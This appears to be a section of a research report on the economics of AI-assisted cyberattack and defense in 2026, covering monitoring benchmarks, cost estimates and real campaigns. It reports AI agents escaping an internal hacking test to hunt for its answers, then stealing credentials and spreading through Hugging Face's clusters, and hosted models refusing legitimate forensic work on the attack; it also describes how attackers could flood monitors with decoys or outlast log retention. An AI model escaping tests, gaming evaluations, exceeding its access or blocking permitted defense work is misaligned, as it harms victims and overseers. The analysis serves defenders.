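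The team then contains the attack by disconnecting machines, canceling stolen passwords and blocking the attacker's way in. A model can suggest these actions within minutes, but a mistake could, for example, take a hospital's records offline, so a person may need to approve the drastic ones.

Monitoring for intrusions involves continuous coverage and investigation. Continuous coverage means checking telemetry all day, whether or not anyone is attacking, and its workload grows with the number of machines and how much they record. Investigation starts with an alert, and its workload depends on how many alerts there are and how hard they are to resolve. Neither workload grows just because the attacker buys more servers, so the compute ratio matters less for monitoring than for finding flaws.

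Having a model read every record is rarely practical. *HIDBench* (2026), a test of intrusion detection on individual computers, condensed its logs because they were too large to give to models directly. On the condensed logs, some models raised too few alerts and missed attacks, while others raised too many false alarms.

### Questions about recorded intrusions

The cost study that tested models on Cybench's hacking puzzles also tested them as investigators. Kassianik and colleagues used Boss of the SOC, a public contest by the log-search company Splunk. The contest has 31 scored questions about two recorded attacks on a fictional company, one on its website and one with ransomware. The models could search the company's logs, look up internet addresses and run code. Each model answered every question three times, with a spending limit of $2.10 per attempt except where the table lists a different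 limit.

| Model | Weights | Share of points | Tool calls per attempt | Cost per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 93.9% | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 92.1% | 17 | $0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 81.0% | 16 | $0.61 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 77.8% | 36 | $0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 73.0% | 48 | $0.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, $4.20 limit | Open | 73.9% | 53 | $0.42 |

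The strongest models came close to their best scores within about 20 tool calls. V4 Flash made far more calls and scored lower. Kassianik and colleagues found that agents often used extra budget on more searches after they had missed the important field in the logs. Two other open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, scored 87.1% and 68.2%.

Doubling V4 Flash's spending limit raised its score by only 0.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −4.9 to +6.9. This wasn't a strong test of whether more money helps, because at the lower limit V4 Flash earned no points on attempts that cost more than $0.80, so a lack of money probably wasn't what limited its score. A separate limit of 250 messages cut off 8 of its 93 attempts at the lower spending limit and 14 at the higher one. Spending above $0.80 did help GPT-5.5, raising its score from 74.1% to 81.0%.

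The scores probably overstate how well the models would do in a real investigation. The contest is old and public, and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points without seeing any logs. For 23 of the 31 questions, the models also received answers to earlier questions as context. After a wrong answer, they lost points but received a hint, whereas a real investigator may never learn that a conclusion was wrong. The attack was recorded, so the attacker couldn't change methods or delete evidence in response to the investigation.

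### Starting from unverified leads

*APTInvestBench*, from September 2026, is closer to open-ended threat hunting. Wang, Li and colleagues built 56 attacks from published reports and generated 16.4 million log records, less than 0.07% of which belonged to the attacks. An agent starts with three unverified leads, two of them false, and must work out what the attacker did.

The researchers ran eleven models on ten of the attacks, varying which parts of the logs were available. On average, the models retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attack actions that could be established from the available logs, but their final reports cited enough evidence for only 25.0%. Someone relying on such a report could therefore miss a compromised machine even though the model had retrieved the evidence for it.

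Better models found much more. With full logs, running only the searches suggested by the leads established 16.4% of the actions. By investigating further, MiniMax-M3 established 59.0% and GPT-6 Astra 80.3%. The logs are synthetic and there was no live attacker, but the test provides less help than the Splunk contest does.

A second investigation may be a better use of money than a longer one. In one comparison, models investigated each attack twice, once with all the logs and once with only the logs from individual computers. Of the actions that both sets of logs could establish, the reports supported 27.5% with all the logs and 25.9% with the smaller set. Only 64.5% of the actions supported by the first reports were also supported by the second, so the two together would have covered about 36%. Some of that gain may come from the difference in logs, so a second investigation with the same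 logs might add less.

The choice of logs also limits what any model can find. Logs from individual computers were enough to establish 85.3% of the attack actions, while network logs were enough for only 37.3%. A defender that can't afford to store both should probably start with the logs from individual computers.

### A yearly bill

The estimate below is for an organization with 1,000 computers. It assumes that each computer produces 10,000 log records a day, that each record is 100 tokens long, and that reading a million tokens costs $1. Ordinary detection rules discard 99% of the records before a model reads the rest.

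The rules and the model together raise 200 alerts a day. A first look at each alert costs $0.47, which is what V4 Flash cost per attempt in the Splunk contest. Four alerts a day get a full investigation. Each investigation costs $14.50, which is what V4 Flash cost for all 31 questions in the contest, plus $100 for an hour of a person's time.

| Item | Daily amount | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
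| Model reads the filtered records | 10 million tokens | $3,650 |
| First look at alerts | 200 alerts | $34,310 |
| Full investigations | 4 alerts | $21,170 |
| Human review | 4 hours | $146,000 |
| **Total** | | **$205,130** |

People account for 71% of the bill but see only 2% of the alerts. The total leaves out log storage, search software, and anyone on call at night. Without the rules, the model would have to read a billion tokens a day, raising the first item to $365,000 a year and the total to about $566,000.

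The cost of monitoring depends heavily on false alarms. At 200 alerts a day, the 0.01% rate would mean about seven real attacks among 73,000 alerts a year. The budget for human review covers 1,460 of those alerts, so the model can wrongly pass on no more than about 2% of the harmless ones. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which one model identified all three attacks without a false alarm. Another also identified all three but wrongly flagged 7 of 32 harmless cases. At that rate, people would have to review about 44 alerts a day instead of four.

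An attacker's extra servers don't change any of these figures, even at r = 1,000. But a small organization pays much of this cost just to have someone watching, and may have to share a monitoring service with others.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts open models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agents entered through a malicious dataset, which exploited flaws in the software that processes users' uploads. They then stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of servers managed together) over a weekend. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own models, mainly an unreleased research model, and that they had escaped from an internal hacking test and were looking for the test's answers.

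Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions. The daily figures come from a summary by the IT company noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | Setting up an outside base and a way to send commands |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | Scouting |
| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | Entering the clusters and the internal network |
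| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials, reaching source code |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrative access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours. The noze summary says a configuration error gave one shared account full administrative rights, so a single stolen credential gave the agents access to several clusters.

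Hugging Face already had a language model sorting its security alerts, and says it discovered the attack by connecting several of them, but it seems to have done so late. According to noze, several monitoring tools picked up signs of the intrusion while it was under way, but nobody combined them in time and the alerts didn't get a high enough priority. In its notice of Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so the response probably began around Monday. The last recorded action came that afternoon, after the security team cut off the intruder's network access.

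To work out what the agents had done, the team first sent the evidence to leading models through their developers' services, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. So Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using a version compressed to roughly half a byte per parameter, which needs about half as much memory as the one-byte format.

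GLM-5.2 helped decode the hidden commands, list the stolen credentials, rebuild the timeline and separate real damage from decoy activity. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had disguised their data. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The company found that the intruders had accessed five datasets that seemed connected to the hacking test, but no other customer content.

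Tokens were probably a small part of the cost. If each action and its output took 1,000 tokens, the whole record would be about 18 million tokens. Reading it once would cost less than $80, even at the $4.40 per million tokens that Z.ai later charged for GLM-5.3's output.

The case shows that a weaker open model can help investigate an attack by a stronger one. Reading and decoding a record of an attack is often easier than inventing the attack, and the investigator can check its conclusions against the logs. But Hugging Face also had evidence that most victims wouldn't have. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that its team had recovered some of the agents' own logs from their outside base.

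It is less clear whether GLM-5.2 could have stopped the attack. Hugging Face didn't name the model that sorted its alerts, and the intruder had already moved through several clusters before the team locked it out. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that the company had probably caught the attack before the humans behind it got involved. He said this before OpenAI's disclosure, and no humans had been directing the attack. A criminal group that wanted to destroy data could have done serious damage over the same weekend.

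Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. On Saturday, the agents averaged about five actions a minute, including those at their outside base. At that pace, they would have taken about 50 more actions during a ten-minute delay and about 3,800 during a 12-hour delay. Paying someone to be on call could therefore have helped more than buying extra tokens to analyze the same alerts.

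### When a model refuses the evidence

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that refused much of the work. According to noze, their safeguards treated analyzing an exploit the same as launching one.

Refusals were much less common in the Splunk contest. Kassianik and colleagues recorded them in 2 of 93 attempts by Opus 4.8, 5 of 93 by Fable 5, and none by the three GPT-5.6 models in the main test. This may be because the models in the contest mostly searched logs, while Hugging Face had to submit large amounts of attack code. A defender could therefore use a hosted model every day without trouble and only run into refusals during a serious incident.

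If a defender's only model refuses a task, the defender can't use any of its compute for that task, however much it has paid for. Running the shared open model locally avoids this and keeps stolen passwords and the attacker's data inside the organization. Delangue, whose company's business depends on open models, argued that they let defenders work without asking permission.

Providers can also loosen restrictions for known defenders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face later joined OpenAI's trusted access program for cyber defense. Such access helps most if the defender signs up before an attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises teams to test their models on real malicious material in advance and keep a local open-weight model available. Hugging Face's guide *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) also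 urges companies to set up such a model early. A small organization may not need to own the hardware, but it does need to arrange access in advance.

### Flooding a monitor or waiting it out

An attacker can use extra compute more quietly to search code than to act inside a network. Suppose each action in the network has a one in 10,000 chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on. An intruder that takes 100 actions has about a 1% chance of setting one off, while one that takes 17,600 has an 83% chance. Most of the agents' actions at Hugging Face failed, and failed actions can leave evidence too. An attacker with spare compute may therefore do better to plan more carefully before it enters.

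An attacker could also create so many false leads that the defender misses the real one. Suppose the team in the yearly estimate can check only 200 alerts a day, and the attacker adds 1,800 decoys. If the team chose alerts at random, it would have a 10% chance of checking the real one that day. Having the model also check the decoys would cost $846 a day, which many organizations could afford for a short time. But if the model passed 2% of the decoys on to a person, they would add 36 hours of work a day.

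A flood like this also makes it obvious to the defender that something is wrong. If thousands of alerts come from one stolen account, the team can disable the account without investigating each alert. Flooding is therefore more useful to an attacker that only needs a few hours, or that wants to hide which data it took, than to one that hopes to stay unnoticed. The defender can prepare by grouping alerts by account and machine, and by checking the most important systems first. But it should be careful with automatic shutdowns, because an attacker could trigger them on purpose.

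An attacker can also go slowly and wait for the evidence to be deleted. Organizations delete logs after a while to save storage, and even a better model can't recover them. When Wang, Li and colleagues applied realistic limits on how long each type of log was kept, the share of attack actions that anyone could still establish fell from 97.3% to 65.3%.

A large attacker with many targets loses little by waiting between steps. Suppose an intrusion takes 100 steps and the attacker takes one step a day on each network. If it works on 1,000 networks at different stages, its agents take 1,000 steps a day and finish ten intrusions a day on average. A victim that keeps its logs for 30 days would have lost the evidence of the first 70 steps by the time the attacker finished.

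An attacker who goes slowly gives the defender more days in which to notice the intrusion. With a 1% chance of detection per day, 37% of intrusions would go undetected for 100 days, and with a 5% chance, fewer than 1% would. Going slowly helps the attacker only if it makes each day's activity much harder to detect. There is little evidence on how well models can detect slow attacks. The detection test in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* excluded attacks whose logs covered very long periods, because having models read them would have cost too much.

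A defender can keep fewer types of records, such as logins, new accounts and the first time each program runs, and store them for longer. It can also change credentials and rebuild exposed servers on a regular schedule, which can force a patient intruder to start again even if nobody has noticed the break-in.

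## Checking the estimates against the attacks of 2026

Most of the results so far come from laboratories, where researchers choose the targets and record every attempt. In the second half of 2026, attackers used AI agents against real organizations often enough to allow a rough comparison.

### What each view predicts

If compute determines who wins, well-funded attackers should break into systems with current updates and protected passwords, using flaws that only they have found. If upkeep determines it, most victims should fall to known weaknesses, such as a missing patch, a stolen password or an insecure setting. A larger budget adds little against these victims, because even a poorly funded attacker can find the weakness.

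Extra compute can also produce more victims without making any one attack stronger. An attacker that looks for the same old mistakes at a thousand organizations uses a lot of compute in total but little on each. A rise in the number of attacks is therefore compatible with both views, and how the attackers got in is a better test.

### State groups with a free tool

In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. Free software was evidently good enough to try against a government, but either a rich or a poor attacker could have run it.

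Many later campaigns used ARTEX, an open-source harness released in July for penetration testing, in which companies attack their own networks to find weaknesses. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the operator of such a tool sets a goal, and the software splits it into steps, runs the hacking tools, reads the results and picks the next step. It does this against many targets at once. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs.

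Two groups linked to China used ARTEX in campaigns that became public in October. Microsoft said that a state-aligned group it calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX to reach customers of the software company ConnectWise. The group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organizations' cloud systems, and took over identities that ConnectWise's applications used to enter customers' systems. In several attacks, they gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organization. The security company CrowdStrike tied the other campaign to a group called Vapor Panda, which targeted more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine.

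State-backed groups are the attackers most likely to have a large compute advantage, yet these two used a free tool against many targets, with little effort on each. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (not CAISI, which tests models) has responded to many such incidents. According to The Hacker News, CISA found attackers using the same tactics and exploiting the same vulnerabilities as before, but working faster and against more organizations at once, which fits the upkeep view.

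Both campaigns could have been cheap. AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token run of GLM-5.2 at $46. At that price, one run against each of 200 organizations would cost $9,200, and one against each of 2,250 would cost about $104,000. Most sign-in attempts would use far fewer tokens than a full run.

The ConnectWise attack fits neither view well. A customer could have maintained its own systems well and still been open to attack through a supplier it trusted. Searching its own code for flaws wouldn't have helped either, but restricting what the supplier's software could do probably would have.

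Criminals also used ARTEX. The FBI's alert of November 13, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. The bureau said the tool lets people with little technical expertise run complex operations against many targets.

ARTEX's developer removed the code from GitHub on October 8, but copies kept spreading. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that between June 1 and November 24, researchers found 8,427 control consoles that operators had left visible on the internet. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the removal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week. The count includes consoles run by security researchers and by companies testing themselves, and a console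 that moves to a new address is counted twice.

About 4,200 consoles were online in the final week. If each ran one agent around the clock, together they would use about 210 servers, at the 20 agents per server assumed earlier. That looks more like thousands of small attackers than a few with a thousandfold advantage in compute. But one console can direct several agents, and a careful, well-funded group would hide its consoles.

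### New flaws and fresh patches

The critical flaws disclosed in October are better evidence for the compute view. They affected PHP, the developer platform GitLab and other widely used software. Before the PHP fix came out, a perfectly maintained website was as exposed as a neglected one. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the patches.

Several sites protected themselves by closing. In examples Mowshowitz collected from those days, the forum 4chan went read-only while it waited for the fix, and the art site Fur Affinity went offline. The Internet Archive saw attacks soon after the announcement. Its staff isolated the flaw, used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP, tested the fixes with simulated attacks run by models on their own machines, and restored the site within a day. Counts of breaches leave out the disruption from such closures.

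Google discovered an operation that relied on published patches instead. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an exposed server running a harness called exploit_agent. The harness compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it, with no human involved. The operator left notes in Russian and seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment had shown that a model could do this against a browser, and this operator was doing it against real websites. The victims were sites that hadn't yet updated, so the operation also fits the upkeep view, provided that good upkeep now means installing a fix within hours or days.

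Zero-days have become more common as well. According to Markovic, Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. A jump that large is unlikely to be chance. But GLM-5.3's weights became public in the second half of August at the earliest, so most of the 22 probably came before anyone could download it. The count also doesn't separate exploits that took a lot of compute from those that took a few lucky runs.

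Google had already found one zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May, says the attacker planned to use the exploit widely and that Google's discovery may have prevented that use. Attackers do have new flaws to exploit, but so far these account for few of the AI-assisted intrusions that officials have described.

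### Official warnings

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to the spread of tools like ARTEX, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. None of the weaknesses that attackers used was new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

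This strongly supports the upkeep view because the NCSC hears from victims in many sectors. But victims can only report what they notice, and the agency describes the current tools as noisy and easy to detect. Google's analysts likewise say the tools "trade stealth for velocity". Victims' reports would therefore underrepresent quiet intrusions through exclusive flaws.

On December 5, the FBI issued another warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. The warning says the campaigns have been running since at least October, and describes AI agents that decide quickly, rework failed requests and use new credentials as soon as they find them. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI didn't name the agencies attacked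 or the people responsible.

Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the attackers combine several small configuration mistakes to gain administrator control. Each mistake might look too minor to fix on its own, but a model makes it easy to try the combinations. The benefit of extra compute to the attacker therefore depends on the defender's upkeep, because more attempts help only while the mistakes remain. The FBI also wants basic containment, such as canceling stolen credentials, to run automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards.

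The NCSC is more cautious about automated defense. In September, its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). If he is right, a defender with as much compute as its attacker could still get less out of it.

### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable?

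In early autumn, Lambert argued that if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had since reached about the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a step change in risk. He thought the warnings of unprecedented harm were testable and would prove false.

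He was answering warnings from April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the fallout "could be severe" if such abilities spread, and Mowshowitz had expected "chaos", with attackers holding zero-day exploits for nearly all software. In August, more than 100 people and organizations signed an open letter warning that the time to prepare was limited, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026).

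The October disclosures came next, followed by a suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Lambert gave little weight to the theft because crypto has a long history of thefts. But on October 30 he wrote that he was "nervous" about his argument, though he still largely stood by it, and was no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expected a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software, and gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability.

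The best reply to Lambert is that defenders had a head start before GLM-5.3 came out, so a fairly quiet September is poor evidence that April would have been quiet without one. Defenders had spent months with models as good or better, and Mozilla, for example, had already repaired hundreds of flaws found with Mythos Preview. If Mythos had been open in April, attackers and maintainers would have started searching for flaws on the same day, and defenders would have lost the benefit of the head start calculated earlier.

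In a related point, Mowshowitz compares October to the Y2K bug, which did little damage because people worked hard to fix it beforehand. On this view, the small number of known PHP intrusions is due to frantic work by site operators and some luck, so it isn't evidence that the danger was small.

Lambert's evidence was also early. In September, Martin noted that attacks had not yet risen to match the record rate of patching. Martin reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had still seen no matching rise by November 3. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the marked rise and dated it to September. These accounts may be consistent, since attacks could have risen by less than patching did, but a month of public evidence was too little to settle the matter.

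The reply has weak points. The PHP Foundation's scan with Mythos seems not to have revealed the full danger of the PHP flaw, so an attacker with an open Mythos might have missed it too. The attackers the NCSC saw used old weaknesses, while the April warnings were about new ones. Attackers could also use resold access to closed models instead of open ones. Up to early December, Lambert's "acceleration" describes events better than "disaster" does. His claim about April is much harder to check, because nobody saw defenders face an open Mythos without preparation.

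### Why these events don't measure the compute ratio

Nobody outside these groups knows what they spent on compute, and some of the compute they used wasn't theirs. ITPro describes an attacker who broke into an organization's cloud systems and ran a team of AI agents there, harvesting credentials on a large scale in less than six hours. The victim was paying for the machines, so even a complete record of the attacker's spending would not include much of the compute.

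The defender's compute, the other half of the ratio, is also missing. Many victims probably weren't running a model, which would make the ratio's denominator zero. Their losses are weak evidence of how a defender would fare with the same model and a tenth or a thousandth of the attacker's compute.

The two sides may also have used different models. The exploit_agent server had connections to several leading closed models as well as local ones. Stronger models will make it even harder to judge an attacker's budget from outside. After two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest cyber range, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organizations to rethink their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC advised them to expose less to the internet and patch within hours. An attacker with such a model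 could break into a well-kept system on a small budget, and outsiders would probably assume the budget was very large.

The public record also leaves out most failures and the quietest successes. Suppose attackers carry out 100 intrusions through known weaknesses and 10 through exclusive flaws. If victims notice and report 80% of the first group but only 5% of the second, the record will contain 80 intrusions from the first group and an average of 0.5 from the second. Exclusive flaws would then seem to account for less than 1% of intrusions when they actually account for 9%.

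Some apparent attacks aren't real. Skinner notes that officials blamed most of the autumn's large US technology outages on technical faults. Markovic says defenders are also dealing with large numbers of AI-written exploits that don't work.

### Data that would sharpen the test

A better test would need at least the following for each campaign:

- the model, the harness and the number of tokens used, which cloud companies, model providers and investigators who seize a server may be able to reconstruct
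- every organization targeted, including those where the attack failed, and whether each had installed its updates
- the date of each attack and the date when a fix for the weakness became available, if there was one
- what the defender spent on searching the same software and on monitoring
- attacks that defenders stopped, and the stage at which they stopped them

The dates of the attacks alone would help show how attackers got in. If most attacks came months after a fix was released, the problem would be poor upkeep. Attacks within a day or two of a fix would point to the patch gap, and attacks before any fix existed would point to zero-days.

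Measuring the effect of a larger budget would take many more cases. Suppose attackers break into 2% of well-kept targets, and spending ten times as much raises that to 4%. Researchers would need about 1,100 well-kept targets at each spending level for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Vapor Panda's whole campaign covered a little over 200 organizations, and it is not known how well kept they were.

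Whenever a zero-day becomes known, researchers could do an easier test by running an open-weight model many times on the version of the software from before the attack, without a hint, and counting how often it finds the flaw. The table shows what that frequency would mean for a defender who had made 20 runs.

| How often a run finds the flaw | Defender, 20 runs | Attacker at r = 10 | Attacker at r = 1,000 |
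| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.4% | 4% | 98% |

A small defender could probably have found a flaw from the top row by looking for it. In the middle row, a tenfold advantage in compute is enough to determine who finds the flaw, and in the bottom row only an attacker with vastly more compute would be likely to find it. If most of the zero-days that attackers use were in the top row, the compute ratio would matter much less than whether anyone had searched.

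Open weights make this test possible because researchers can use the exact model that was available before the attack. They should avoid any model trained after the flaw became public, since its training data might include the flaw. The prompt should not contain a hint, because a run that starts with one, as Chainguard's search of PHP did, would make the flaw look easier to find than it was.

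## Dividing a small budget between searching, repairing and monitoring

A defender outspent tenfold is at its greatest disadvantage when searching for flaws. Spending more on writing patches soon stops helping, and the cost of monitoring depends mostly on the defender's own network. Putting every spare dollar into searching would therefore be wasteful, but a defender that stops searching leaves in place the flaws that only the attacker has found. Two mathematical models from October 2026 help with dividing the budget.

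### Finding flaws as fast as fixing them

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) builds on the queue of open flaws that Yun and colleagues studied. New flaws appear at random at an average rate γ. The defender finds each one at rate δ, so a flaw goes unnoticed for 1/δ on average. It then joins a repair queue like the one described earlier. The staff repair flaws at rate μ, which leaves them spare capacity of μ − γ. A flaw spends 1/(μ − γ) in the queue on average.

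Meanwhile, attackers gather. Some find the flaw independently, and each active attacker attracts others at rate λ. Each also exploits the flaw and leaves at rate θ, so the crowd tends to grow at rate λ − θ. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

λ − θ < δ  and  λ − θ < μ − γ

If either condition fails, a few flaws stay open so long and attract so many attackers that the average has no limit. Real attackers would run out of victims, however, and in a second version of the model, where attackers gradually lose interest, the average stays finite.

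In the paper's example, γ is 0.8, μ is 1 and δ is 0.25. The crowd of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, and they exploit each flaw 34 times on average. Suppose AI then doubles the defender's discovery and repair rates, and the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others. The crowd now grows at 0.55. Spare repair capacity rises from 0.2 to 1.2, but the discovery rate rises only to 0.5. Because this is below the crowd's growth rate, the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite.

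The defender could avoid this by dividing the same capacity differently. Cosandal and colleagues prove that for a fixed total of δ + μ, the number of exploits is lowest when δ = μ − γ. In the doubled case, that means moving capacity from repair to discovery until δ and μ − γ both equal 0.85. Their formula then gives about 3.8 exploits per flaw, far fewer than before AI.

This suggests that a defender can check how it divides its budget by comparing how long flaws go unnoticed with how long they then wait for repair. The two times should be about equal if speeding up repair takes as much of the budget as speeding up discovery. If it takes four times as much, a defender that wants to minimize the average time flaws stay open should let repair take twice as long as discovery.

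The model describes a crowd, so it has no exact equivalent of the compute ratio. If extra compute lets attackers find flaws ten times as fast without attracting others any faster, the example's 34 exploits become 340. The model also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and leaves out the possibility that an attack alerts the defender.

### When an attack stops paying

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) ask how much defense would make an attacker give up. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a plan and the other responds after seeing it. They designed their model for attacks on AI systems, such as a document whose hidden instructions hijack an AI assistant.

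The defender first buys a discovery rate d and a rate e for ending a break-in once it has happened. The attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching. Each unit of effort costs c and finds flaws at rate k, and the attacker gains v for every unit of time that it keeps its access. If the attacker searches at a total rate A, it finds the flaw first with probability A/(A + d) and keeps its access for 1/e on average. Searching isn't worth the cost if

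d × e ≥ v × k / c

In one numerical case, the right side equals 4, and d and e both start at 1. The attacker then succeeds half the time. A break-in costs the defender 8 per unit of time, so the defender's expected loss is 4. Raising d by one unit costs 1.5, and raising e by one costs 2. The defender does best with d at 1.09 and e at 1.63. This costs 1.40, about 90% of which goes to raising e, which ends break-ins sooner. The attacker's chance of success falls to one in three and the expected loss to 1.63, for a total of 3.03. Stopping the attacks completely would cost 3.43, so it is cheaper to accept some risk.

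For an ordinary network, d is the speed of finding and fixing flaws before an attack, and e is the speed at which the monitoring team removes an intruder. The race and the value of a fast response still apply. If better tools make the attacker's search ten times as productive at the same cost, the threshold rises tenfold, but the defender can meet it by making d and e each about 3.2 times as large. Making the attacker richer doesn't by itself change the threshold, because in the model the attacker can already spend as much as is worthwhile. A defender may therefore be able to deter a wealthy criminal group, but a state that values access very highly would be much harder to deter.

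The model fits some attacks badly. For example, a thief who copies a database in the first hour loses little by being thrown out the next day. Real attackers also can't see exactly how a defender has divided its budget, and the model's numbers are illustrative.

### Removing code and services

Suppose the number of flaws found grows logarithmically with search, and the attacker's search budget is r = 10 times the defender's. The attacker's stock of exclusive flaws is then proportional to ln(1 + r), or about 2.40. If the defender doubles its search budget, r falls to 5 and the logarithm to 1.79, which cuts the stock by 25%. Removing half of the code that an attacker can reach cuts the stock by 50%, if flaws are evenly spread. The defender would need 4.3 times its original search budget to achieve the same cut by searching alone. At r = 1,000, doubling the search budget cuts the stock by only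 10%, while halving the reachable code still cuts it by 50%.

The table compares the two choices at r = 10, using the same three growth curves as before. It assumes both sides put their full budgets into the remaining code.

| Growth of findings | Exclusive flaws at the start | Search budget doubled | Exposed code halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saturating | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Logarithmic | 35 | 26 | 17 |
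| Power law | 161 | 146 | 122 |

Removing code works best in every row. It helps least under the power law, because the attacker searches the remaining half of the code more thoroughly and keeps finding flaws there.

With logarithmic growth, removing half beats doubling the search only if that half contains more than a quarter of the exclusive flaws. An old file format that few people have examined could easily hold that many, but simple display functions might not.

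An organization that writes no software can still remove services. Cosandal and colleagues mention a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against the print-management software PaperCut. The attacker ran code on a first victim in under four hours and compromised at least 440 exposed installations in 48 countries. Taking a print server off the public internet would have made it much harder to reach.

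Hiding a service from the internet doesn't work when nobody knows the machine is exposed, or when the service has to be public, like a hospital's patient portal. It also doesn't protect the service from an intruder who is already inside the network.

### Safer languages, proofs and barriers

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most errors in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. By November 2, Anthropic's dashboard publicly showed about 95 catalog entries for flaws found by Claude, and roughly two-thirds described such errors. That share may be high partly because a crash makes these errors easy to confirm.

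Fixing a whole family of flaws at once saves a lot of searching. Suppose a program has 100 flaws in ten equal families, and each round of testing hits one of the 100 at random, whether or not it is already fixed. Majumdar and Chavan's formula gives an average of about 519 rounds to clear them all if each fix removes one flaw, and about 29 if each fix removes the whole family.

Rewriting a program in Rust leaves mistakes unrelated to memory in place. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) names two such flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding and that attackers are known to have exploited. One let attackers insert database commands in the publishing system Ghost, and the other let them forge login sessions on a file server. Programmers can also turn off some of Rust's checks, and Rust programs often call older C code. One memory error on the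 dashboard, in the network monitor Suricata, was in a Rust file. Rewriting a large program can take years, so a small project might start with the parts that read untrusted files.

A sound formal proof shows that code meets a written specification for every possible input, so no amount of computing will find an input that makes the code violate it. The attacker can still look for anything the specification left out, such as a permission rule that nobody wrote down. Majumdar and Chavan used the proof checker Lean to verify that a filter blocks every attack on one list and lets through every harmless prompt on a second list. Covering a whole family of attacks would need a broader specification and a separate argument. For most small defenders, proof is practical only if somebody else has already proved a component they can use.

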